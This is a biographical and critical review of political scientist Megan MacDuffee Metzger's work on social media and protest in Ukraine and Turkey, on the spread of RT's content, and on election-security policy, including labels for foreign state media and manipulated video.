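# Megan MacDuffee Metzger's career, from research on social media and protest to digital policy at Stanford

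## Training, posts and current role

Megan MacDuffee Metzger is an American-trained political scientist who studied how protesters and governments use social media. In debates about AI governance, people cite her mainly for a 2019 article she wrote with Eileen Donahoe, a lawyer and the first American ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council. Metzger and Donahoe argued that governments and companies should govern AI through existing human-rights law.

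Metzger trained as a specialist in protest, mostly in and around the post-communist world, and studied very large numbers of tweets. Little in this early work pointed towards AI. She then held a fellowship in Russian studies, joined a policy programme at Stanford University and later, it seems, moved into the technology industry. The dates of these moves are incomplete, and several web pages still give her a Stanford title she probably no longer holds. The list of her scholarly papers uses her full name, while most institutional pages use "Megan Metzger".

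### New York University

In March 2019, while visiting Miami University in Ohio to give a talk, Metzger discussed how she came to the subject on the statistics podcast Stats + Stories. In the episode, *So What is RT Exactly?*, she traces her interest to a stay in the Czech Republic as a high-school exchange student. There she learned about the protests of 1989, when crowds in what was then Czechoslovakia brought down a communist government within weeks. At about eighteen she was "really astounded by this idea that people could overthrow such a powerful force". She had wondered from a young age how citizens get a voice in the state, though she wasn't sure why. She gave this account long after the event, and people do tidy up their own origin stories, but it fits her later work.

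Metzger took her doctorate in politics at New York University, where her adviser was Joshua Tucker, a specialist in elections and public opinion in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. In 2012 Tucker had co-founded the university's Social Media and Political Participation (SMaPP) laboratory, which collected social media posts to study political behaviour. Metzger joined the lab as a graduate student. It had funding early on. Tucker (2025) lists in his curriculum vitae a 2012 grant of just under $1 million from the National Science Foundation for a project on how social media use affects political participation.

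That backing mattered because a researcher studying tweets from a protest has to collect them continuously while it goes on and needs somewhere to store them. Metzger's data sets held millions of tweets, sometimes tens of millions, and she told the podcast's hosts that she had been lucky to find the equipment in place. She still had to learn how to handle it. Her team selected tweets by keyword, for instance, so they had to check whether adding more keywords changed the results. The lab's papers now appear on the website of a larger centre that Tucker and colleagues set up in 2019, which Tucker's site now calls the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics.

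Tucker was also an editor of *The Monkey Cage*, a blog on which political scientists explained their research to a general audience, and he got Metzger writing for the public early. She credited him for this and said she had "almost lucked into" it. On 1 June 2013, in the first days of the protests around Taksim Square and Gezi Park in Istanbul, Al Jazeera English ran a piece by Tucker, Metzger and Pablo Barberá, another of Tucker's doctoral students, on the protesters' use of Twitter. The centre's list of her work, CSMaP's *Megan MacDuffee Metzger*, has ten entries from 2013 to 2019. The first five are quick analyses and a report on protests that were still going on or had only just ended. The journal articles and a book chapter date from 2016 onwards.

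Four of those five early pieces concern Euromaidan, the mass protests in Kyiv and other Ukrainian cities from November 2013 to February 2014. The protests began when the government declined to sign an agreement with the European Union and ended when the president fled the capital. The lab published its first analysis on 4 December 2013, using data from the morning of 25 November onward, so Metzger and her colleagues were collecting data almost from the start.

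According to *Megan Metzger*, a short biography for the Danyliw research seminar on contemporary Ukraine, she also did fieldwork in Ukraine in 2014, while still a doctoral candidate. The biography doesn't give the month, place or method, so without a paper that reports it, we can't assume that she interviewed people on the barricades or used the fieldwork to check the Twitter data. The fieldwork does show that she had some experience of the country beyond social media.

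Her dissertation was about social media and protest, mainly in Ukraine and Turkey. By her own account, she was optimistic when she began it, asking how social media could help a movement mobilise and whether there were side effects. While comparing what people inside and outside Ukraine had shared during Euromaidan, she noticed how often those outside were passing on material from RT, which led her to her next subject.

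RT, the Russian state's international news organisation, began in 2005 as Russia Today. Metzger told Stats + Stories that its stated purpose at first was both to show foreigners a Russia beyond the communist past and to offer a Russian view of the news. After Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, RT's editor-in-chief began to describe it openly as a weapon in an information war. Metzger knew of RT before she saw it in her data, but had done little work on it.

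Metzger received her doctorate in 2017. Tucker lists her under that year among the students whose committees he chaired, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which took her on that September, described the degree as recent.

### Wisconsin

The post in Madison was a fellowship with the Wisconsin Russia Project, which aimed to strengthen the study of Russia at American universities. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the project with a $1 million grant to the university, which the project dates to September 2016. The grant paid for postdoctoral fellows, visiting graduate students and visiting researchers. *Wisconsin Russia Project Researchers Make Connections Across Campus*, from the university's Center for Russia, East Europe, and Central Asia (CREECA), explains that a wider aim was to start joint projects between researchers in Wisconsin and in Russia.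 Metzger was one of three fellows announced that September. The other two came from Russian universities, one to work on income distribution and growth, the other on governance and electoral fraud.

Her topic was the effect of new technologies on the political strategies of the Russian state. This was a change from her work in New York, where she had mostly studied how protesters used Twitter. The interview suggests a reason for the change. Metzger thought the Turkish authorities in 2013, and to some extent the Egyptian authorities before them, had been slow to respond online because the tools were still new. By 2019 she doubted that many governments were still so unprepared, and she thought states were just as able to use social media as their citizens.

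The Wisconsin Russia Project has given two different dates for Metzger's fellowship. Its announcement *Post Doctoral Fellows Arrive in Madison* (2017) lists her as a fellow for the 2017–2018 academic year. In a later notice about her podcast appearance, the project gave the dates as 2018–2019.

The first date is almost certainly right. Metzger gave a public lecture in Madison on 5 October 2017 about outsiders' part in online discussion of Euromaidan. The listing, CREECA's *Social Media, Non-Locals and Information During EuroMaidan* (2017), already describes her as a postdoctoral fellow, so the fellowship can't have begun in 2018. A fellowship that ran into the summer of 2019 wouldn't fit either, because the Wisconsin Russia Project (2019) called her a former postdoc in a news item of 1 March 2019. She may have stayed on for a few months into a second academic year, which would make both labels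 partly true. A mistake in the later heading is the simpler explanation, particularly as the text beneath it describes her as an alumna.

### Stanford and the Global Digital Policy Incubator

By early March 2019 Metzger had joined Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator (GDPi), where she was a research scholar and the associate director for research. The exact starting date isn't public, but if she served out her year in Wisconsin, she moved between the summer of 2018 and February 2019. Tucker lists her as a "Research Scientist", but the title in the podcast's biography is the better one to use because it dates from when she held the job. Stanford's notice of the interview, CDDRL's *So what is RT exactly?*, also lists her as associate director for research.

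GDPi brings technology companies, governments and civil-society groups together to work out norms and policies for digital technology. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development, and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) launched it in 2017, with Donahoe as executive director and the democracy scholar Larry Diamond as principal investigator. It succeeded Diamond's Program on Liberation Technology, which had studied since 2009 how technology helped democracy. GDPi was also meant to deal with technology's threats to democracy, and to propose policy as well as do research.

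The founders of the Global Digital Policy Incubator were already interested in AI and human-rights law before Metzger arrived. CDDRL's launch announcement, *Hub for global digital policy launches at Stanford*, lists "artificial intelligence-based governance" as one of four areas of work, alongside digital rights, digital security and the governance of the internet across borders. It also commits the programme to "new articulations of existing international human rights and humanitarian law", which is very close to the position that Donahoe and Metzger took on AI in their 2019 article. The Incubator held its launch event, a conversation between Donahoe and Hillary Clinton, on 6 October 2017, one day after Metzger's lecture in Madison. The general approach was therefore the programme's, and very likely Donahoe's, before it was Metzger's. This doesn't settle who contributed what to the article,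 and Metzger may well have shaped its argument a good deal.

The biography that accompanied the podcast, from the same year as the AI article, describes her own research as primarily about RT's place in the Russian state's online strategies. It doesn't mention AI, though it describes a broader interest in how technology changes people's and states' access to information. This suggests that she took up AI governance through her post at GDPi, alongside a research programme she had brought from New York and Wisconsin.

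GDPi has moved within the university, which can make one job look like two. It was still part of CDDRL when Metzger gave her interview. In June 2019 Stanford opened its Cyber Policy Center. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021) lists GDPi as one of the centre's four original programmes, along with the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of social media. Metzger also worked on the report on protecting American elections that marked the centre's opening. GDPi was still there when the centre had grown to six programmes and become a joint venture with Stanford Law School.

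The Global Digital Policy Incubator later returned to CDDRL. An older version of its statement of purpose, *Our Mission*, places it at the Cyber Policy Center. By April 2026 the statement named CDDRL instead, with the rest almost word for word the same. No dated notice of the return has turned up. Both centres belong to the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, so the move was fairly modest. References to Metzger "at CDDRL" and "at the Cyber Policy Center" can therefore describe the same post.

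### After Stanford

Metzger apparently still held the Stanford post in November 2019. That month the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a commentary on synthetic and manipulated media to which she contributed, and Carnegie's contributor page, *Megan Metzger*, lists her GDPi title. The date she left is unknown.

Pages like Carnegie's are poor evidence of where she works now, because contributor biographies usually aren't updated after publication. Tucker's curriculum vitae, from mid-2025, still lists her at "Stanford University", but its list of former students apparently hadn't been updated either. It describes another former student as "starting fall 2024" in a job that should by then have been most of a year old.

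The only source found for her later career is The Org's *Megan Metzger*, a profile on a website that publishes companies' organisation charts. In February 2026, it listed her as a senior user experience (UX) data scientist at Microsoft Security, based in New York. People in such jobs typically study data on how customers use a product to improve its design. The profile also listed Meta as an earlier employer, without a job title or dates. It described her as a "trust and safety professional", the industry's term for someone who works on abuse and harmful content.

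The Org's profile is clearly about the right person, since it lists the doctorate in politics from New York University, the posts in Wisconsin and at Stanford, and the research on social media and protest. It also lists research on political behaviour in post-conflict societies, which matches none of the titles on the New York centre's list of her work. That may make the profile more credible, because someone compiling it from her published papers would be unlikely to include this research, so the text perhaps comes from a résumé that Metzger wrote. However, the profile is undated, and The Org doesn't place her on any team or in Microsoft's chart. No statement from Microsoft, Meta or Metzger has turned up to confirm either job. She has probably moved into industry, but The Org is the only source for her exact title at Microsoft.

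The order of her jobs is also inferred. Her 2019 biography runs from New York through Wisconsin to Stanford with no obvious gap, so she could have worked at Meta only after Stanford or before graduate school. After Stanford seems much more likely, given the trust-and-safety label. If so, she wrote about how human-rights law applies to technology companies before she had worked for one.

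## What the research on social media and protest found

Metzger and her co-authors observed how people used social media during protests and described it in detail. By her own account, they made less progress on the much harder question of whether a protest would have gone differently without social media.

### How social media might help a protest

The review essay *Social Media and EuroMaidan* (Metzger and Tucker, 2017) starts with information, because people are more likely to join a protest if they expect others to turn up. Before the internet, news of a protest spread by word of mouth, on flyers, or through newspapers and television, which governments could often control. On social media, news travels faster and further, and anyone can post it. It often comes from a friend or colleague, which helps readers judge whether to trust it. Metzger and Tucker add that people can use these networks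 to organise without the backing of a party or union, and that the networks may outlast the protest.

In *How Social Media Facilitates Political Protest* (2018), Jost, Barberá and six colleagues, including Metzger, reviewed studies of protests in the United States, Spain, Turkey and Ukraine. They too found that people used social media to trade practical information, such as details about transport, police presence and medical help. They also stressed motivation. Both supporters and opponents of a protest post about anger, fairness, belonging to a group and the group's chances of success. The shape of a network also affects who sees a message, and may differ with people's politics.

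A well-known objection came from the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who argued in 2010 that online networks consist of weak ties, which don't get people to take serious risks. Metzger and Tucker reply that people's Facebook contacts also include their close friends and family. They cite a survey by the political scientist Olga Onuch, in which 37.2 percent of Euromaidan protesters said they came at least partly because they had read on Facebook that friends were going. This is probably the best evidence in the essay, but Onuch surveyed only people who had turned out, so her figure doesn't show how many others saw the same posts and stayed home, or how many of the protesters would have come anyway.

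### Facebook and Twitter during Euromaidan

Euromaidan was a promising case because it began, in part, on Facebook. On 21 November 2013 the journalist Mustafa Nayem asked people angry about the abandoned EU agreement to comment on his post. He proposed that they all go to Independence Square if at least a thousand were willing to join him, and a few thousand people went.

By 28 February, when SMaPP Lab (2014) published its main data report, the lab had collected more than 3.6 million tweets with the main protest hashtags. Metzger and Barberá analyzed the data under Tucker's direction and also tracked activity on Facebook.

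They found that protesters used Facebook for practical organising, mostly in Ukrainian. The main Euromaidan page drew more than 125,000 likes within two weeks. Its organisers posted maps of places with free tea, advice on how to avoid provocation by government agents, and where to gather. Other pages offered help with legal problems and, as the violence grew, medical care.

Twitter was less active than Facebook at first, and its users wrote in a wider mix of languages. In the early weeks people sent about 120,000 tweets with the main hashtags, 33 percent of them in Ukrainian, 28 percent in English and 24 percent in Russian. Among users whose tweets carried a location, 69 percent were tweeting from Ukraine, many of them in English. Metzger and Barberá suggested that Ukrainians used Facebook to organise at home and Twitter to tell the rest of the world about the protests.

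That's plausible, but the numbers alone don't establish it. Metzger and Barberá didn't report how many users in Ukraine wrote in English, and with 31 percent of geolocated users abroad, foreigners could in principle have written most of the English tweets. The efforts Ukrainians organised are better evidence. Volunteer groups such as EuroMaidanPR translated news into English, and in January 2014 Ukrainians abroad organised a "Twitter storm", with participants tweeting #digitalmaidan during an agreed period. It became one of Twitter's top trending hashtags. Metzger and Tucker report, however, that tweets in the local language rose at moments of crisis, which suggests that Ukrainians were also using Twitter to inform each other.

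Twitter activity jumped when the worst violence began on 18 February. In HuffPost's *Tweeting the Revolution* (2014), Barberá and Metzger counted over 250,000 protest tweets in 24 hours, about twice the total for the first weeks. Tweets peaked at 30,000 an hour, up from a previous high of about 10,000. The share of tweets in English rose from 44 to 53 percent over a few days. Ukrainians didn't seem to be tweeting any less than on other busy days, so Barberá and Metzger thought that foreigners had joined in. They left open the possibility that Ukrainians were writing in English to attract foreigners.

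*From Cyberspace to Independence Square* (Brantly, 2019) later looked at this using a broader collection of posts from Twitter, Facebook, blogs and other sites. When people in Ukraine posted more in English, people in 14 other countries posted more about Euromaidan. Each extra post in Ukraine was associated with 0.27 or 0.78 extra posts abroad, depending on the statistical model. But Brantly assumed that influence ran only outward from Ukraine, and foreigners may have been reacting to the same events.

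The protests also seem to have brought people onto Twitter, the reverse of the usual story that social media leads to protest. Each tweet's data includes the date its author opened the account, and the lab found a spike in new accounts just as the protests began. The Russian internet company Yandex separately reported that Ukraine's Twitter users more than doubled between July 2013 and July 2014.

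Metzger and Tucker also drew on interviews from Kyiv in July 2014, so at least some of Metzger's fieldwork informed her published research. The interviews cover things that researchers can't see in public posts. Protesters used Facebook's private messages to plan activities that might get them into trouble. One man had helped raise money through Facebook for a field hospital, which protesters built after police began arresting people who came to emergency rooms with certain injuries. For security, his group eventually accepted donations only in person. Some groups that had found supplies for the protesters later did the same for the Ukrainian army. Metzger and Tucker saw this as an early sign that such networks can last, though they noted that the war was hardly a separate cause from the protests.

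### People inside and outside Ukraine

For her dissertation, Metzger looked more closely at the foreigners. She separated geolocated users who were in Ukraine during the protests from those who weren't, and compared what the two groups shared. She lectured on the same subject in Madison in 2017, but CSMaP's list of her work includes no article on it.

In this comparison, she noticed people abroad sharing material from RT but found little sign of people in Ukraine doing the same. Without a published paper, nobody can check the size of the two groups or how reliable the difference is. If the difference is real, foreigners amplified what Ukrainians wrote and also brought in a different account of events.

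Salari Rad (2026), in *Misperceptions in Protest Affect and Action Among Resident and Diaspora Activists*, examined the same divide in Iran, surveying 1,254 people inside and outside the country about the protests there between 2009 and 2012. The two groups described the experience of protest in similar ways, but people abroad underestimated how positively those at home described it. The study builds on the 2018 review by Jost and colleagues, but it examines how the groups perceived each other and doesn't test whether online activity raised turnout.

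### Language as a sign of identity

Many commentators treated the Ukrainian crisis as a conflict between Ukrainian and Russian identities. In *Tweeting Identity?* (2016), MacDuffee Metzger, Bonneau and colleagues examined whether political shocks had pushed ordinary people back towards one of these identities.

Earlier research suggested that threat and insecurity make people more conscious of their ethnic group. Most of it relied on experiments, election results or what people said about themselves. Metzger and her colleagues wanted to observe behaviour instead, and many Ukrainians use both languages, so a tweet often involves a choice. The test went like this:

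1. Distinguish Twitter users who prefer Ukrainian from those who prefer Russian.
2. Pick out moments of heightened political tension between late 2013 and the end of 2014.
3. See whether each group falls back on its preferred language after those moments. If identity has become more important, the first group should use more Ukrainian and less Russian, and the second should do the opposite.

They found no evidence of this in either group as a whole. After Russia annexed Crimea, both groups unexpectedly began using *more* Russian.

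The Crimea result is hard to explain if language simply reflects identity, since people who preferred Ukrainian were presumably not starting to feel more Russian. The lab's earlier reports suggest another explanation. If Ukrainians wrote in English to reach foreigners, they may have written in Russian to reach Russians or argue with them. Because people on Twitter choose a language partly for its audience, the study's null result is hard to interpret. It could mean that identities did not harden, or that they hardened without changing the language people tweeted in.

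Abramenko, Korovkin and Makarin (2024), in *Social Media as an Identity Barometer*, dispute the 2016 paper by name. They gathered 36 million original tweets sent from Ukraine between 2012 and 2022. Among those in Ukrainian or Russian, the share in Ukrainian rose gradually after Euromaidan, then from 53 percent in January 2022 to 79 percent that November, after Russia's full-scale invasion. They also examined profiles on VKontakte, a Russian network similar to Facebook, where users can list the languages they know. Between September 2013 and March 2014, the share listing Ukrainian fell in only 44 of 856 settlements.

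The VKontakte figures are a reason to think that identities did shift in 2014 and that the earlier test missed it. The Twitter evidence for that period is weaker. Abramenko and colleagues compared changes across provinces with surveys of ethnic identity and found a statistically significant match for VKontakte but not for Twitter. They suggest that switching the language one writes in may take more effort than editing a profile. They reject the conclusion, which they attribute to Metzger and her colleagues, that the language of posts may be a poor guide to whether ethnic identity has become more important, but their own suggestion is close to it. Finding no jump after particular events is also compatible with a slow drift over several years.

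A large enough shock does seem to show up in Twitter data. In *The Russian war in Ukraine increased Ukrainian language use on social media*, Racek, Davidson and colleagues studied 4.5 million tweets from 62,712 users between January 2020 and October 2022. They separated changes in who was on Twitter from changes in how users behaved, and found a steady shift towards Ukrainian that sped up greatly once the invasion began.

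### Gezi Park and Occupy Wall Street

The lab's Turkish collection was even larger, with more than 22 million tweets about the Gezi Park protests (CSMaP, 2013). The main hashtag alone appeared more than four million times. When it had appeared 1.8 million times, *Twitter and the Turkish protests* (Barberá and Metzger, 2013) compared it with #jan25, the hashtag of Egypt's 2011 uprising, which had appeared in fewer than a million tweets. The comparison is loose because Twitter had grown between the two protests.

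The Twitter conversation about Gezi was also more domestic than the Ukrainian one. Susskind (2013) reported in *In Turkey, The Revolution Will Not Be Televised, It Will Be Tweeted* that about 90 percent of geolocated tweets came from within Turkey. The Ukrainian figure of 69 percent counts users rather than tweets, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. The researchers thought Turks were using Twitter to make up for missing news coverage. Metzger later recalled that CNN's Turkish channel showed a documentary about penguins while CNN International showed the protests.

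In *Digital Dissent*, Langer, Jost and colleagues (2019), again including Metzger, studied people's motives for taking part in Occupy Wall Street. They analysed 23,810 tweets from the day of a demonstration on 1 May 2012 and 664,937 tweets that 8,244 users had sent in the two weeks before it, classifying the contents partly by hand and partly by machine learning. Liberals and people who identified with the movement were more likely to take part. Expressions of anger and self-interest were either unrelated to participation or associated with less of it. The 2018 review had listed anger among the emotions that people exchange online around protests, but angry messages may circulate widely even if the people who write them are no more likely to take part.

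### What the tweets leave out

Researchers found most of these tweets by searching for protest hashtags or keywords, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. *Advances in Using Social Media to Understand Protests* (2015) makes this criticism bluntly and cites 2013 work by Barberá and Metzger as an example of reading too much anti-government feeling into such data. Collecting only tweets with a protest hashtag mostly finds people who already care about the protest. Their tweets can't show how many others were indifferent, and a hashtag doesn't reveal where its user is. Searching for extra keywords, as Metzger's team did, can find tweets that would otherwise be missed, but not people who never mentioned the protest.

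Location data solve part of the problem, but Metzger told Stats + Stories that geolocated users were a small, unrepresentative subset. Protesters who fear the police have a good reason to turn location off, so the people missing from the data probably differ from those in it. The 69 percent figure and the comparison of people inside and outside Ukraine both depend on this subset.

Twitter also had few users in Ukraine. Estimates from 2012 ranged from under 300,000 to about half a million, in a country of more than 44 million people, while Facebook had over three million by 2013. VKontakte was the most visited social network. Metzger said in the interview that much of the pro-Russian and anti-Maidan activity took place on a Russian site, so her data probably leaned towards people who favoured closer ties with the EU. The same bias may have affected the study of language and identity, because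 the Russian speakers most likely to fall back on Russian after a political shock may not have been on Twitter.

### Did online activity bring people onto the streets?

The lab has sometimes claimed more in its public summaries than its research showed. CSMaP's *A Breakout Role for Twitter?* (2013) says that online activity during Gezi had "a spillover effect into offline action", but counts of tweets can't establish such an effect.

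Tucker, Nagler and colleagues (2016), including Metzger, were more careful in their chapter *Big Data, Social Media, and Protest*. They asked what patterns in the data would be inconsistent with a link between social media and protest, then looked for some of them in Turkey and Ukraine. For example, if few people in either country had tweeted about the protests, Twitter could hardly have mattered much. They concluded that social media had a "potentially important role" in both places. This test is a sensible place to start, but it is easy to pass because people also tweet about protests that would have happened anyway.

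In their 2017 essay, Metzger and Tucker write that research had not yet shown a direct connection between online action and offline change, but they conclude that Euromaidan "puts to rest any lingering doubts" that social media can be consequential in mobilising and organising protest. They make a good case about organising, since it's hard to see how protesters would have arranged carpools across the country or collected donations so quickly by older means. But their claim about mobilising relies heavily on Onuch's survey, which can't support so strong a conclusion.

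By 2019 Metzger was cautious about measuring the effect of social media on protest. Asked how one does it, she replied, "I'm not sure that any of us have succeeded in doing it". She thought researchers could measure some of the information people receive and see how movements use these tools. But she said it was "really hard" to show that something online caused something offline, or that a protest wouldn't have happened without it.

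Brantly's study, also from 2019, reports such an effect. He gathered nearly 5.8 million relevant posts from 21 November 2013 to 1 March 2014. He took the size of the crowds in Kyiv from GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from world news. After discarding outliers, he had 93 days of data. More posting on one day predicted higher turnout the next, but higher turnout didn't predict more posting the day after.

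Brantly relied partly on a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series help to forecast another. Despite its name, the test doesn't rule out a common cause. If opposition leaders announced on Saturday that they would rally on Sunday, people would post about it on Saturday and turn up on Sunday, even if the posts persuaded nobody. A police attack could lead to angry posts at once and a bigger crowd the next day.

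The turnout figures are another problem, because they come from GDELT, which Brantly himself calls "notoriously noisy". If some newspapers reported a crowd the day after it gathered, that delay alone would make the measured turnout lag behind the posts. Daily data also can't show changes within a day, and Metzger and Barberá had seen tweets rise and fall with events by the hour. Brantly's finding that crowds didn't lead to more posting may only mean that people posted about them the same day.

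So his result is suggestive but doesn't overturn Metzger's view. Abramenko and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ruben Enikolopov, Makarin and Maria Petrova, who found that the rise of VKontakte helped spur the 2011–2012 protests against electoral fraud in Russia. That makes a similar effect in Kyiv easier to believe, but it doesn't show how many of the people on Independence Square would have stayed at home without Facebook.

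## Russian state media, elections and manipulated video

Metzger had noticed people abroad sharing RT material during Euromaidan. She told Stats + Stories that RT was the most retweeted news source in her data and the second most retweeted account overall. She wanted to know whether RT was shared as widely in other situations, and why.

### RT and the war in Syria

Metzger next looked at Syria with Alexandra Siegel, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford who had also studied at New York University. The fullest public account of their study is Project on Democracy and the Internet's *When State-Sponsored Media Goes Viral* (2019), the abstract for a workshop talk that May. The study used over 21.8 million English and 11.3 million Arabic tweets from August to November 2015, the months around Russia's military intervention that September.

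RT was the most shared news source about Syria in English, ahead of the *New York Times* and the BBC, and in Arabic, ahead of the Saudi network Al-Arabiya and Qatar's Al Jazeera. Metzger said in the podcast interview that RT came first in Arabic only among outlets that employ journalists, which leaves out Islamic sites that mostly publish religious material but sometimes summarise the news. That exclusion is reasonable, although anyone asking where Arabic speakers got their news of the war might want to count those sites.

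Metzger and Siegel found no evidence that bots or trolls drove RT's success. They attributed it to technique, since RT used more prominent hashtags and posted more tweets than other outlets. But an outlet that posts more can get more retweets in total even if each post is less popular, and the abstract gives no figure for retweets per post.

An outlet can also rank first and still have only a small share of the total. Golovchenko studied Twitter debates about Crimea and found that RT accounted for most of the impact of Russian state media. But RT was competing with many popular Western outlets, so the combined impact of the Russian outlets was relatively low. The same could be true of Syria.

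The Syria study's numbers are striking, but they come from a workshop talk, and no published version has turned up. Without one, nobody outside the project can check how Metzger and Siegel looked for bots, or how they decided that RT had "successfully advanced narratives" in favour of the intervention.

### What a retweet shows

Metzger counted retweets because she couldn't measure how many people had seen a post. She said that someone who retweets a post must have looked at it long enough to decide to press a button, unless the account is a bot. Retweets therefore give a minimum for exposure, since many more people will have seen the post without sharing it. They don't show that anyone was persuaded, because people share articles they haven't read or want to mock, and someone who shared RT's version of the Syrian war may already have believed it.

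Crilley, Gillespie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RT's Audiences*, studied RT's followers instead. From a sample of the 2.6 million accounts following RT's main international Twitter account, they were able to analyse 10,391, and they collected tweets from the year to November 2019. Most followers very rarely engaged with RT's posts and tended to follow mainstream news channels as well. Crilley and colleagues concluded that following RT exposed people to its content but did not mean they endorsed it, and warned against judging the whole audience by its most vocal members.

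These results are mostly compatible with Metzger's. She and Siegel counted retweets, whoever sent them, while Crilley and colleagues described the typical follower, who retweeted little or nothing. A few keen sharers, plus people who came across RT under a popular hashtag, could have produced the Syrian totals. Metzger seems to have seen the audience similarly. In *Invasive Propaganda or Different Perspectives?*, a student's report of Metzger's lecture at Miami University, Newell mentions a small loyal group who shared RT's articles even when the articles had no Russian angle.

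The evidence on bots is harder to reconcile, because Crilley and colleagues found that RT's followers were far more likely to be bots than the average Twitter user. This doesn't refute the Syrian finding, since bots that follow RT may not retweet it and the two sets of data are about four years apart, but it makes the missing details of Metzger and Siegel's test more important.

The Russian state also had a great deal at stake in both crises, Euromaidan and Syria, and RT may do less well in an ordinary week. Metzger told the podcast's hosts that she was trying to get a larger random sample to see how people shared RT from day to day, and that she didn't yet have a good picture of who was sharing it.

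She had begun studying American users in a 2018 working paper with Steven Wilson, also unpublished, on that year's midterm elections. It ranked RT between Vox and the *Huffington Post* among Twitter users in the United States in the week before the vote. Newell adds that people who shared RT were concentrated in strongly partisan districts, and suggests that RT may have been trying to divide voters. But most American districts lean heavily towards one party, so this means little without knowing where people who shared other news sources lived.

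Retweet counts also don't measure any influence RT has through other journalists. Yang, McCabe and Hindman wrote in *Does Russian Propaganda Lead or Follow?* (2024) that before their study, no one had quantitatively analyzed how RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, affected other outlets' coverage.

### A state agenda or fake news?

When an interviewer asked Metzger whether RT was fake news, she said no. She said RT does real journalism, some of it very good, and that its coverage of Occupy Wall Street had won awards. In her view, every news organisation has some bias, but RT differs from others because a government drives its agenda. Vladimir Putin had spoken of using it to undermine the "Anglo-Saxon domination" of the world's media.

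The distinction is useful, but the two categories overlap. Metzger's example of the agenda was that RT kept denying that Russian soldiers were in Crimea for much longer than other news sources did. That denial was false and also served the state. The idea of a single agenda also has critics. Crilley and colleagues cite the Russia specialist Mark Galeotti, who argues that no one agency dictates what RT's journalists cover.

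If most of what RT publishes is true, fact-checkers can't do much about it, and the risk is that people don't know whose account they are reading. Metzger thought it "fair enough" for people to choose RT as long as they knew what it was. She worried more about those who came across it by accident.

### Labels instead of a ban

*Securing American Elections* (McFaul, 2019), a report Stanford published in June 2019, turned this view into recommendations for the US government and technology companies to act on before the 2020 presidential election. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, edited the report, and Metzger co-wrote two of its eight chapters. She wrote one of them, chapter 4 (page 35) on foreign media organisations, with the law professor Nate Persily and Zachary Krowitz.

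Persily, Metzger and Krowitz point out that most discussion of Russian interference in 2016 concerned secret accounts, although RT and Sputnik operated openly. RT attacked Hillary Clinton, praised Bernie Sanders in the Democratic primary, and gave the Green candidate, Jill Stein, a lot of airtime. They cite a ranking in which RT was the 30th most shared news source on Twitter for election stories, just below Vox and ABC News.

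They recommend three measures:

- Outlets registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a disclosure law from 1938, should have to carry a notice such as "sponsored by the Russian government" on broadcasts and videos, and where possible on text and images online.
- If a permanent notice would restrict speech too much, the law should at least require one for 60 days before a general election and 30 days before a primary.
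- Social media companies should voluntarily add similar notices when users share the material. Before elections, they should also demote these outlets' posts and refuse their advertising.

The American government had already made RT and Sputnik register under FARA, which required registered agents to put a conspicuous statement on material they distributed. The first proposal would therefore strengthen an existing rule. The argument for it is that RT had hidden its origins well. RT had dropped "Russia" from its name, and the state paid for its American channel through a chain of companies.

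The First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the American constitution, makes it difficult to ban a foreign state channel. Persily, Metzger and Krowitz write that it doesn't protect foreign governments or their agents. But Americans may have a right to hear what those governments broadcast, and a law keeping a foreign channel off the internet would raise new constitutional questions. A label leaves the audience free to watch. The Supreme Court had also been fairly tolerant of labels, and in 1987 it upheld the Foreign Agents Registration Act's definition of foreign agents' material as "political propaganda".

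A ban would also have to define what it covers. The BBC, Al Jazeera and France 24 all have ties to governments, and Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, which owned Fox News, was once an Australian company. A test based on foreign funding would catch respectable broadcasters, and officials would have to judge journalism to apply a test based on intent.

Persily, Metzger and Krowitz also feared retaliation. This argument is weaker for American public broadcasters at least, because Russia had already barred Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty from its airwaves in 2012 and Voice of America in 2014. Russia could still retaliate against private American news organisations.

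The third recommendation fits poorly with the others. A company that demotes a post makes it harder to find, usually without telling anyone, which is closer to a partial ban than to disclosure. The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from doing this, but if Americans have an interest in hearing foreign media, demotion harms that interest too.

### Rules between countries

Metzger's other chapter, chapter 7 (page 57), is about international norms. It is a poorer guide to her own views because it has seven authors, with Donahoe first and Metzger last. The chapter starts from people's right to choose their government, which human-rights treaties already protect.

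Some of their nine recommendations are for the United States to reaffirm existing rules. For example, countries should treat voter rolls and voting systems as critical infrastructure, which would bring them under a G20-endorsed norm against attacking such systems. Others are for new commitments or institutions. Political parties would pledge not to use hacked or fabricated material, and democracies would set up centres for sharing intelligence on interference and hold a yearly summit. An ambassador-rank official would lead the American effort. The Justice Department would advise social media companies on how to respond when foreign governments press them to censor users or spread disinformation.

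Some critics say it is hypocritical for the United States and the EU to complain about Russia when they pay for programmes to promote democracy abroad. Donahoe, Metzger and their co-authors "strongly disagree". They say legitimate help aims to let people express their will, is open about who is behind it, and doesn't spread false information.

The test of intent won't settle many arguments, because every government says it means well. Openness is much easier to check, but a clearly labeled RT broadcast would pass that part of the test. The case against RT would then depend on its intent and accuracy.

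Chapter 7 also takes a harder line on falsehood than chapter 4. It says that nobody should tolerate an effort to "knowingly distribute false information" to influence an election. That rule is unobjectionable as a pledge between parties, but an American law imposing it would probably fail, since courts have struck down most state laws against election lies.

### Manipulated video

Metzger's clearest statement on policy is a short memo she wrote alone, one of four in *The Legal, Ethical, and Efficacy Dimensions of Managing Synthetic and Manipulated Media* (Stanton, Kadri and colleagues, 2019). The Carnegie Endowment commissioned the collection for private meetings of more than 100 experts before the 2020 election. In it, "synthetic" media means deepfakes, which are made with AI, and "manipulated" media means any other digital falsification. The page is dated 15 November 2019, but Metzger cites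 a message from January 2020, so she or Carnegie must have revised the text later.

The memo reviews what social media companies can do about such material. Metzger judges each measure by whether fewer people see a fake and whether fewer believe it. The same distinction between exposure and persuasion limits her work on RT.

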